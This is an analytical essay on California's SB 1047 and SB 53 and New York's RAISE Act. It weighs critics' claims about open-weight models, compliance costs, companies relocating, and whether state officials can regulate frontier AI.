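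The column correctly listed what counted as a derivative but wrongly suggested that a developer would be liable whenever a derivative did harm. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had violated the bill, whose main safety duties depended on what was reasonable. The August amendments also made clear that a developer was responsible only for harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal modified a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

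Reason also treated "available for public use" as a synonym for "open-sourced", although a closed chatbot that anyone can sign up for is in public use too. The tests, incident reports and audits that the column presented as burdens on open-source developers applied equally to companies that kept their model weights secret.

The column was right that the July text required an annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury. The April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already contained the clause. The August amendments replaced the certification with an ordinary statement of compliance. Calvin wrote that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, although existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply.

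Even the earlier perjury clause was less threatening than some critics believed. Ball wrote in February that whoever signed the paperwork would be guilty of a felony if they turned out to be wrong about a model's safety. But perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been enough. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* welcomed the removal of criminal liability but said the bill would still fine researchers enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. A covered model cost more than $100 million to train, so these fines seem unlikely to have reached individuals or small companies.

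The amendments made another part of the bill stricter. Reason reported that outside audits would start in 2028, the date in the California State Assembly committee's June amendments, but the final text changed the start date to 2026.

Reason called "critical harms" a "vague catch-all" that courts could interpret broadly. The phrase was the bill's name for the harms the column had just listed: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harms to public safety. The column presented the duty to prevent "critical harms" as a further requirement. It also omitted the words "on critical infrastructure" when describing the cyberattack clause, which made the clause sound broader than it was.

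The definition contained one open-ended item, "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A court would have had to decide what was comparable to a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage, and developers could not have known in advance which disasters counted. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so this one would not have made an ordinary fraud or a defamatory chatbot a critical harm.

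### Foresight and control

Reason argued that developers would need "superhuman foresight" to predict and prevent misuse of their models, though the same column noted that the bill asked for "reasonable safeguards". The July text required "reasonable assurance" and the final text "reasonable care", and neither standard makes a developer responsible for misuse that no sensible person would have expected. Reason's stronger objection was that the bill gave no concrete guidance on which safeguards would be enough. Under the final text, developers had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but following that guidance did not guarantee compliance.

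Developers of open models can easily foresee the most important misuse, which is that somebody will train away the safeguards. SB 1047 required their testing procedures to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. But developers have no way to stop people from removing safeguards, so the columnists are much more convincing when they argue that developers cannot control misuse than when they argue that developers cannot foresee it.

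Suppose a company finds that its new model refuses to explain how to attack a water system, but gives precise instructions once someone has trained the refusals away. If the company offers the model only through its own servers, it can maintain the refusals and watch for people trying to get around them, and a court might consider that reasonable care. If it publishes the weights, it can't rely on refusals that others can train away. It would have to remove the dangerous knowledge, perhaps by filtering the training data, or keep the model closed. But if the modified version offers only what an ordinary person could find elsewhere, the company could publish the weights without fear of liability under the bill.

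The bill would therefore have discouraged the open release of covered models that are dangerous without their safeguards. That was the intention, and a critic has to explain why such models should be public anyway. Most of the columns did not discuss this case. Ball did, and he accepted that models might become too dangerous for their weights to be published, but he did not think they had reached that point in 2024.

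A more serious worry is that companies would also hold back safe models because they could not be sure how a court would judge them. Publishing weights usually brings in little money, so even a small legal risk could outweigh the commercial benefit. Tech Policy Press's 2026 commentary *Is open-source AI really the dangerous path?* estimated that open models accounted for about a third of usage but only 4 percent of the value captured. This part of the columnists' prediction is plausible, although nobody can say how many releases the bill would have prevented.

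Reason's conclusion that the bill would be a "death knell to open-source AI development" went too far. The largest Llama model that Meta released in July 2024 took about 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold, and nearly all other open models were much smaller. Developers could have kept publishing models of that size with no new duties. Academics cited in the column made the milder prediction that companies would release their models under more restrictive licenses.

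### Ball's claim that the bill would outlaw open models

In "California's Effort to Strangle AI", Ball wrote in February 2024 that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly throughout the country. It would not have outlawed all of them, because even the original text applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with similar capabilities. The open models that Ball praised in the same post matched GPT-3.5, which was well behind the best systems by then. Developers could also publish a covered model if they determined that they could reasonably rule out its having a hazardous capability, even after later modifications.

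His claim was much closer to the truth for covered models that could not meet that test. Their developers had to adopt safeguards before release, and those Ball quoted included preventing anyone from using the model to make a derivative that caused a critical harm. No one can prevent that once the weights are public. The rule on similar capabilities, which lawmakers had dropped by June, might also have covered more open models over time, as small teams matched those capabilities cheaply.

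By August, Ball had narrowed his claim. He wrote that the bill would make open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" at the frontier, and specified that he meant future frontiers, not the models then available. Pirate Wires (2024) similarly predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI" because liability would make publishing powerful models riskier. These forecasts are debatable, but they fit the bill's scope far better than the earlier claims did.

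### What the amendments changed

The Carnegie Endowment noted that Senator Wiener cited two changes as evidence that he had listened to open-source developers. Lawmakers limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" and added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the shutdown duty favored open developers, contrary to opponents who thought open models could not comply, because the bill excused these developers from shutting down copies they could not reach. He also considered this exemption dangerous, since nobody would be able to switch off an open model that turned out to be harmful.

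The fine-tuning rule determined when responsibility passed to the person who had modified a model. Calvin explained that no agency could lower the $10 million figure and that people would count only their own fine-tuning, so a startup that began with a heavily fine-tuned model would not have to add the previous owner's spending.

| What someone does with a downloaded covered model | Who has the duty of care for the result |
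|---|---|
| Runs an unmodified copy | Original developer |
| Combines it with other software | Original developer, for harm to which the model materially contributes |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Original developer, on Mowshowitz's reading, though the text is unclear |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, but with fewer than 3×10^25 operations | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with at least 3×10^25 operations | Whoever did the fine-tuning |

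If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3×10^25 cost $30 million. At that price, the original developer would have remained responsible for other people's fine-tuning projects costing just under $30 million. The $10 million figure would have mattered only after computing prices had fallen by more than two-thirds.

The third row of the table is uncertain because the final text of the California bill was least clear about the cheap modifications that worried people most. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A court could still have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm, and developers had to test for the effects of modifications regardless.

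### What they left unsolved

The amendments helped people who build on open models more than the companies that publish them, which still had to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions from causing a critical harm. Ball complained that the bill did not address the risk that technical measures against harmful fine-tuning might make a model worse at other things. A court could have considered this tradeoff when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but the developer would have had to decide how to handle it before any court ruled.

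The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it, "to the extent reasonably possible". A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, but the publisher of an open model has no record of what people do with downloaded copies. The qualification would probably have protected open developers from an impossible demand, but they could not have been certain it would.

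Every developer also had to send the attorney general a yearly assessment of whether its safety protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm. Ball called this a mandatory letter in which open developers would have to describe their models as less secure than closed ones, and he feared that officials would use the letters against those developers. The requirement applied to closed developers too, but he was right that an honest open developer would usually have more to disclose.

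Another provision could have hurt developers who published a model after a competitor had. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but a covered model did not count as "elsewhere". If one company had already published a covered model that gave dangerous instructions, a competitor publishing another could not have relied on this exclusion and would have had to argue that its own model added nothing material. The rule sensibly stopped companies from using each other's models as an excuse, but it would have done little to reassure a developer whose rivals were beyond California's reach.

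Concern about the bill's effect on open source extended well beyond free-market circles, and open-source organizations were not satisfied with the changes. Brooks (2024), then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, warned on August 23 in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might still suppress open releases. Mozilla (2024), which develops the Firefox browser, had commented on the bill together with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. After the final vote, Mozilla asked Governor Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source.

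### Li's objection and Bengio's reply

Reason also relied on the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above a certain threshold. She argued that developers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody else might delete. She thought universities would suffer most, because students and researchers depend on open models and have far less computing power than the large companies.

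By the time Li wrote this, the bill already excluded derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement. A shutdown might have cut off people using a model on the developer's servers, but not those who had downloaded it. Marcus made the same correction in an open letter to her, *Dear Fei-Fei*. Li also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, but a newly trained model had to exceed both. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that they might not if governments invested much more in public research. A university would have to spend more than $100 million on a single training run to reach it.

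Her concern about access does not depend on these details. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, universities would have had less to study, whether or not the law applied to them. She also had a stake in the industry. Fortune (2024) reported in September that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

Bengio replied in Fortune on August 15, the day Wiener's office announced the amendments. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the model was already public, and "we can never go back," he said. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange the article.

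The example shows well why a release is irreversible, but SB 1047 would not have prevented the harm, which is terrible but not a critical harm as the bill defined it. Bengio was more persuasive when he argued that a democratic process should set the acceptable level of risk, because otherwise the most reckless or overconfident company will set it for everyone. One company's decision to publish weights exposes people who had no say in it. He also conceded that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Bengio and Li therefore agreed that the bill would constrain some open releases, but disagreed about whether it should.

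### The federal report on open weights

A Reason column contrasted the bill with a July 30, 2024, report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The column quoted NTIA's advice that the government should "refrain from immediately restricting" the wide availability of weights for the largest systems. It left out the beginning of the same sentence in NTIA's announcement, which recommended that the government develop new capabilities to monitor potential risks (NTIA, 2024).

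The agency's advice was also provisional. Its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), limited the recommendation against restrictions to "currently available systems", while SB 1047 was written for future ones. NTIA said the government should collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. The report supports Reason's view that openness is valuable and that a ban would have been premature. It gives much weaker support to the column's objection to testing and reporting, which would have produced some of the evidence the agency wanted.

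### Petti on secrecy and concentration

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in Reason on September 22, 2026, Matthew Petti wrote that would-be regulators, including leaders of the AI industry, were pushing to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would prevent the public from understanding what AI can do and from developing the technology to defend against harmful uses. In his view, fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and more concentrated.

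Some who did not share Reason's politics were also concerned about concentration. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, described a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced systems only if a few private companies let them. He thought this was bad for safety as well as for competition.

The charge of secrecy does not fit the California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, and SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks. The charge of concentration is stronger, since any law that makes it legally safer to keep a model closed favors companies that already do so. But Petti's description of the industry was too simple. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred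 other companies had backed an open letter in favor of open weights. Anthropic, the most notable absence, issued its own ambiguous statement.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued against the related theory that companies exaggerate the danger to get their competitors banned. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but Petti had not denied that. Petti described the belief in superintelligence as almost religious, and people who sincerely fear a technology can still support rules that put it in too few hands.

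### Open models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now come from China. Astral Codex Ten wrote that this makes open weights seem foreign and almost unpatriotic. Parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights over concerns about China but have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

China's lead in open models supports arguments on both sides. Supporters of open weights say that criminals will get such models regardless, so everyone else should have them for defense. A duty on American developers would also remove only part of the risk, because a terrorist could download a Chinese model instead. But China's lead weakens the prediction that safety legislation would be what held American open models back, since they fell behind without SB 1047. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, blamed the lag on decisions by companies such as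 OpenAI and Meta to keep their most capable models closed, and said the companies were invoking speculative risks.

SB 1047 never took effect, so its influence on open releases can only be forecast. SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a poor test of those forecasts. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, it requires them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard. An open developer can therefore comply by describing what it does. A company that kept a model closed because of the law would not have to say why, so a lack of public examples would not prove that the law had no deterrent effect.

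## What the bills would cost developers and California

Free-market columnists made several economic forecasts about the bills, including the warning about open-source models, and often presented them together. In two consecutive paragraphs of his Reason column, Greenhut wrote that AI companies could easily build in Austin or Seattle instead, that SB 1047 would expose the industry to "incalculable penalties", and that startups lacked the legal and compliance staff to cope. The R Street Institute predicted that China and other countries might gain what California lost.

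These claims need separate evidence, because a law can cost OpenAI very little and still ruin a startup, and companies can move from California to Texas without slowing American AI.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the columnists offered |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance is expensive | Staff time, fees and computing that the law adds to what developers already spend | Rinehart's estimate of hours for New York's bill |
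| The law deters startups | Startups that fall under it, or lose funding or access to models because of it | Greenhut's remark about legal resources; R Street's forecast that more small companies would cross the threshold |
| Companies leave California | More departures than from comparable states, with the law as the reason | Greenhut's mention of Austin and Seattle |
| American progress slows | Later releases or less research than the country would otherwise have had | R Street's forecast about China |

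Only Rinehart gave a figure for any of these costs. Greenhut's word "incalculable" was wrong for the civil penalties, which the bill capped, but fairer for damages, which a court could have added and no company could have estimated in advance.

### Rinehart's estimate for New York

Rinehart (2025) tried out his method that March in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed to comply with a rule in its first year and in each later year. He chose three rules for which officials had already published estimates. Two came under California's consumer privacy law and covered risk assessments and automated decisions. The third was a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced AI models report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

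| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

In March he concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. In June he wrote of the same test that the models often came close to the official figures but predicted higher costs in later years. The June summary is more accurate, because although Claude's estimates were far above the official ones every time, ChatGPT's range started below the official estimate for all three rules.

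Rinehart (2025) then applied the method to the RAISE Act in a City Journal op-ed, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He reported that, by the leading models’ estimates, a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He compared the first-year burden to one full-time employee. With a 2,080-hour working year, the range is about half to one and a third full-time employees.

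The highest estimate for later years was nearly six times the lowest. Rinehart took this spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be, but it may be due more to the method. Even for the federal rule, which mainly required companies to fill in a survey, Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's.

The test in March could not show that the models were accurate, because it compared their forecasts with official forecasts, and nobody had recorded how many hours companies actually spent. Rinehart himself explained why the official numbers were a poor benchmark, citing a federal audit that found one agency had overestimated a paperwork burden by more than 12 million hours. He called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a "gut check".

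Chatbots can also make arithmetic errors. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an undated answer from Claude that an unnamed user shared online, gives a total of 1,200 to 1,600 hours for each later year, but its items add up to only 800 to 1,115. It includes hours for choosing an auditor and preparing for the audit, but not the auditor's fee or any time for running safety tests. The answer may have no connection to Rinehart's work.

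Rinehart's hours also seem to count all the work of complying, when they should count only the work a law adds. Alex Bores, the assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would require few changes to what most AI companies were already doing. If he was right, companies would have spent much of that time anyway. Rinehart thought some of the duties were redundant, and asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should still have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. One answer is that an audit can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without showing that the plan was good enough.

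Rinehart's estimate may not match the bill that passed. Rinehart put the penalties at 5 percent of compute costs, rising to 15 percent, or $5 million to $15 million. According to *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the legislature's version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers have since amended the act again, before any company had to comply with it.

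### The hours in dollars

The wages in Rinehart's March article can be used to convert these hours into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000, and each later year between $28,000 and $161,000. The highest figure is 0.28 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, though benefits and office costs might double it.

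Even at a much higher wage, the estimated cost is small compared with the cost of training. Rinehart quoted a market rate of $395 an hour for some software engineers. At that rate, the top estimate comes to $1.1 million, or 1.1 percent of the cost of the training run. The hours would have to be nine times higher for that share to reach a tenth. Rinehart also cited the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought the federal reporting rule alone could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, which is less than 1 percent of the training cost.

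The staff-hour estimates exclude the auditor's fee, better security and the computing power needed for tests, any of which could cost more than the paperwork. If ten developers each needed Rinehart's highest estimate of hours, paid at the lawyers' wage, they would together spend less than $3 million on staff time in the first year. The cheaper rule in the break-even calculation above cost $20 million a year, so developers could also spend a good deal on testing and auditing before exceeding that figure. Rinehart complained that advocates of AI safety laws "tend to downplay compliance costs", but his estimates are some of the best evidence that the paperwork would have been cheap for the companies concerned.

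### Which companies the laws cover

In September 2024, no known model was large enough to fall under SB 1047. In *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness*, Rinehart expected the next generation, including GPT-5, to reach the compute threshold. The table shows which companies were close then and which probably fall under SB 53 now. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so most entries are inferences from the companies' models, budgets and revenue.

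| Company | SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google | Not yet, but expected with the next generation | Yes, with the full duties |
| Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Not yet, but likely soon | Almost certainly, with the full duties |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Not yet, but able to afford a covered model | Probably, with the full duties |
| A startup using another company's model | No, unless it did fine-tuning on a very large scale | Normally no |
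| A startup training its own frontier model | Only above $100 million in training cost | Yes, with lighter duties up to $500 million in revenue |

In 2024, no company had finished a covered model, and about seven had the means to train one soon. OpenAI and Anthropic were startups in that they were young and relied on investors, but they had plenty of lawyers. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, noted that Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon. He asked how a startup could be rich enough to train an unprecedentedly expensive model but too poor to test it and report the results. Salib made the same point about New York's bill, writing that the few startups with nine-figure compute budgets "can probably afford to write down and follow a safety plan".

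Greenhut's claim that SB 1047 would place "particular burdens" on startups is wrong about direct costs for nearly all of them. The stronger argument is that small companies would bear costs indirectly.

### Costs that reach startups indirectly

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* (2024) repeated the warning about open models on behalf of entrepreneurs, saying they would lose tools they could not build themselves. The Center, whose corporate advisers include Meta, Amazon and Google, cited two startups that use AI, one to help cities measure water quality and the other to reduce wasted energy. Neither obviously needs a model large enough to fall under the bill, though a startup that needed the best open model available would have had more reason to worry.

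Suppliers could also raise their prices. Alessi warned in *New York needs balance in AI* that the RAISE Act would push significant costs onto the small and medium-sized businesses that use AI. But a developer with $500 million in revenue could recover Rinehart's top figure of $283,000 by charging an extra six cents on every $100 of sales. If the true cost were ten times as high, the increase would be about 60 cents.

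Frazier wrote in Lawfare that laboratories just below New York's threshold would have to spend money preparing to cross it, and that a $10 million fine could destroy a small laboratory but would be a cost of doing business for a large one. The preparation looks affordable, since Rinehart's top estimate is about a third of 1 percent of the training costs of a company that had spent $80 million on training. Frazier's point about fines is stronger, though SB 1047 had partly addressed it by tying the penalty to each model's training cost. The bills could also affect developers through investors, who might still worry about a lawsuit for damages because they could not cap the loss.

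Andreessen Horowitz presented its campaign against SB 1047 as a defense of "little tech". Lovely pointed out that the firm had also invested in OpenAI and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company. The firm therefore stood to gain from protecting large companies as well as small ones, though this does not refute the argument about investors.

Critics also expected lawmakers to widen the laws later. So far, lawmakers have narrowed the thresholds instead. California added a revenue test in SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York has replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, which leaves fewer developers with the heaviest duties. A future legislature could still reverse this.

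Some free-market critics also disliked the exemption for smaller companies. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, objected in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* that the revenue test in SB 53 "penalizes firms based on their size rather than their risk profiles". This is a reasonable criticism, but the revenue test is also what protects startups, and a legislature that followed Omaar's advice would have to give small developers more duties or large ones fewer.

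*Automated Compliance* (2026), a LawAI paper, accepts that large companies bear compliance costs more easily than startups do. It proposes that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This would reduce the cost of reports and record-keeping, but a company would still have to pay for the delay if its tests found a problem.

### Would companies leave California?

Columnists, the industry and its allies in Congress all warned that companies would leave California. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* added that departing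 companies would take their tax revenue with them.

The bill's scope is a strong reply to the argument that developers would leave California to avoid it. Wiener (2024) told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duties depended on doing business in California, not on being located there. A developer that moved to Austin would have had the same duties unless it also gave up all its business in what Wiener called the world's fifth-largest economy. Withholding one model would not have been enough if the company still sold other products in the state.

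After the veto, Greenhut undercut his own warning by writing in the American Spectator that SB 1047 "would have become the de facto national standard". If so, developers could not have escaped the bill by moving to Austin or Seattle.

A company might still leave because it took the bill as a sign of what California would do next. Future taxes or employment rules might apply only to companies in the state, and founders who expected more of them could start somewhere else. Evidence for this would be hard to collect, since high rents and taxes also drive companies out. Greenhut mentioned that the Bay Area had been losing technology companies and jobs for several years, so some departures after SB 1047 would have happened without it.

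In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument" that the industry had also used against the state's data privacy law, "with that fear never materializing". He gave no figures for relocations. But Newsom wrote in his veto message, which Greenhut quoted, that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, six years after the privacy law passed. That count rules out a general exodus of the industry, but it doesn't show that the law drove nobody away, because the AI boom may have drawn companies in despite the law.

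The privacy law was also a much larger burden. A set of newer rules under it would cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year, according to the official assessment that Rinehart examined. That is more than a thousand times what ten AI developers would spend under the RAISE Act by his top estimate.

In the CalMatters commentary *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (2024), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice argued that technology companies' threats to leave California "ring hollow" because startups have a better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. The threats still seem to have worked. Wong's *State Yields on AI Laws* (2025), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that technology companies had told politicians to back down from restrictive AI rules or see them leave, and that activists blamed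 this pressure when some politicians weakened or dropped bills. This makes the prediction that companies would leave harder to test, because legislators who give way don't learn whether the companies meant it.

### Progress in the country as a whole

Slower national progress would be the most harmful of the four outcomes, and the columnists offered the least evidence that it would happen. R Street wrote that SB 1047 would "strangle" AI innovation "in its crib" by making developers seek the state's permission at every step, and that fees paid to a new agency would act as a tax on new models. The final bill did not create the agency or require permission.

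A better argument would have been about delay. Suppose a new model will bring in $1 billion a year, and its developer's lawyers hold it back for a month while they decide whether the safeguards are reasonable. The company postpones about $83 million in revenue, nearly 300 times Rinehart's highest estimate using the lawyers' wage. If a competitor releases first, the company permanently loses some of that revenue. Customers also wait a month longer to use the model. SB 1047 could plausibly have caused such delays, although the large laboratories were already testing their models before release, and the bill was meant to delay dangerous models while developers repaired them.

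Omaar objected to the number of laws rather than the content of any one of them. She praised several parts of SB 53, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, but wrote that other states would pass similar laws with different details, so companies would have to do the same work several times. She concluded that state action "creates fragmentation that harms innovation by definition". Whether it does depends on how much the laws differ. In February 2026 the Carnegie Endowment found that New York's law had largely converged with California's, and that developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that advocates of federal preemption had expected.

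### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and early assessments contain little about its economic effects. About a month later, Wiener, who also wrote that law, said it was too soon to judge whether it was working, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Carnegie's finding from the same month concerned how well two states' laws fit together, not what companies had spent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the laws that passed were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Such laws would probably cost little, though this is inferred from their contents rather than measured.

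None of these assessments establishes whether SB 53 has raised compliance spending, moved companies out of California, reduced investment or delayed a release. Compliance spending would be the easiest to measure if developers disclosed the hours and money they spent on the law beyond their existing safety work. Continued investment would prove little by itself, since Wong described a "massive investment spree" in California before the law took effect. A useful study would need to compare California with other states, or companies just above the $500 million revenue line with those just below it, but there are probably too few frontier developers for the second comparison to work.

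Release delays in 2026 are especially hard to attribute to California law because the federal government began intervening in releases that June. Even a clear finding that SB 53 cost very little would not settle the argument about SB 1047, which had stricter requirements and larger penalties.

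## Who should write the rules

Some objections to SB 1047 concerned who would write and enforce the rules, rather than the cost of compliance. Several columnists argued that public officials know too little about AI to regulate it. Several also argued that any rules for frontier models should come from Washington, not California. Congress has since considered enough AI proposals to show how these writers reacted to federal rules.

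### Do officials know enough?

In his September 2024 column for Reason, Greenhut recalled testifying in another state about a bill to tax and regulate vaping devices. The lawmakers passed sample devices around and looked at them "with apparent bewilderment". He asked how many California lawmakers could truly understand AI models if such simple gadgets had baffled these lawmakers. He was just as doubtful about the officials who would apply the law. He wrote that anyone who understood the technology as well as its designers would be a billionaire in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, not a state worker in Orangevale, a suburb of Sacramento. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, made a similar complaint that month in The Washington Times (2024), accusing state lawmakers of interfering with technologies "they clearly do not understand".

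Greenhut's case depends on three claims:

1. Legislators do not understand how AI models work.
2. People who do understand them work in industry, where the pay is far better.
3. A government without such people cannot write or enforce sensible rules.

The first claim is probably true of most legislators, but few could explain how a reactor or a cancer drug works either. Legislatures usually deal with this by setting a goal and hiring specialists to pursue it. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out that thousands of scientists work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site. Many of these people could earn more elsewhere. They also don't need to be as skilled as the designers, because checking whether a company ran a test properly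 takes less skill than inventing the product.

SB 1047 required even less of officials. Under the California Legislature's final text, developers would have written their own safety protocols and hired their own auditors. A legislature that knew it did not understand the technology would have good reason to write a law this way. This would have solved only part of the problem, because a judge would eventually have had to decide whether a protocol was reasonable, and a state agency would have had to update the compute thresholds and audit rules every year.

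Greenhut's evidence about the state's competence was stronger than his evidence about its knowledge. He noted that California had promised to end poverty but could not pay unemployment benefits without sending billions to fraudsters. That is a fair reason to doubt any new state program. He contrasted the state with his local public utility, which promises only to keep the lights on and nearly always does. But electricity is also a complicated and dangerous technology, and public bodies run or regulate its supply. His example suggests that government can handle such a technology when given a narrow task.

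### Ball on what regulators want

Dean Ball worried less about what regulators know than about how they would spend their time. He made this argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which discusses SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024. He assumed that within 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the income of well-organized groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups and from the politicians who depend on them.

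He then asked the reader to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division, the agency that the bill, as then drafted, would have created. If AI disasters were common, the FBI and other agencies would take over much of the work. If disasters were rare, the staff would have little to do but file paperwork and would look for ways to prove their worth. Parents might start using AI to teach their children at home, or send them to cheaper private schools that relied on it. Public schools would lose pupils and lay off teachers, and the teachers' unions would want someone to act. The AI tutors would probably run on the same frontier models that the Division already oversaw, so its staff might re-examine the developer's safety paperwork, find fault with it, and encourage a lawsuit. Grateful legislators would then give the Division more staff and wider powers.

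Ball's argument would hold even if every official were honest and an excellent engineer, and even if AI could do harm. Rinehart's September 2024 article gave examples of agencies stretching their powers. The Federal Communications Commission had spent two decades in and out of court over how it read its authority, and the FDA had tried to regulate tobacco under a law about drugs and medical devices. The tobacco case fits Ball's prediction well. The Supreme Court stopped the FDA in 2000, but Congress gave it the power in 2009.

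### What the Division and the board could have done

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Division's duties in its June analysis. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general about possible violations, accredited outside auditors, published anonymized safety reports and charged fees to cover its costs. It could not have licensed a model, blocked a release or taken a developer to court.

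Ball worried most about the Division's power over fine-tuned models. He wrote that it could lower their compute threshold "at will", perhaps until the law covered nearly any model useful in schools or law offices. He was right that the June text set no minimum cost for these models. But the committee called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained", because any new threshold had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards and apply to the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. Under those requirements, a threshold designed to protect teachers' jobs would have been hard to defend in court.

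The legislature evidently shared some of his concern. The committee noted that the Division would decide whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it, so it placed a five-member board above the Division. LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a mid-2024 version, contained both bodies. By the end of August, lawmakers had removed the Division, enlarged the board to nine members and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

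| Power | Frontier Model Division, June 2024 | Board of Frontier Models, final text |
|---|---|---|
| License models or block releases | No | No |
| Sue developers | No, but could advise the attorney general | No |
| Change the compute thresholds | Yes, from 2027 | Could approve or reject the Government Operations Agency's changes |
| Bring cheaper fine-tuned models under the law | Yes, within limits | Not below $10 million |
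| Control auditing | Accredited auditors | Could approve or reject the agency's audit rules |
| Charge developers fees | Yes | No |

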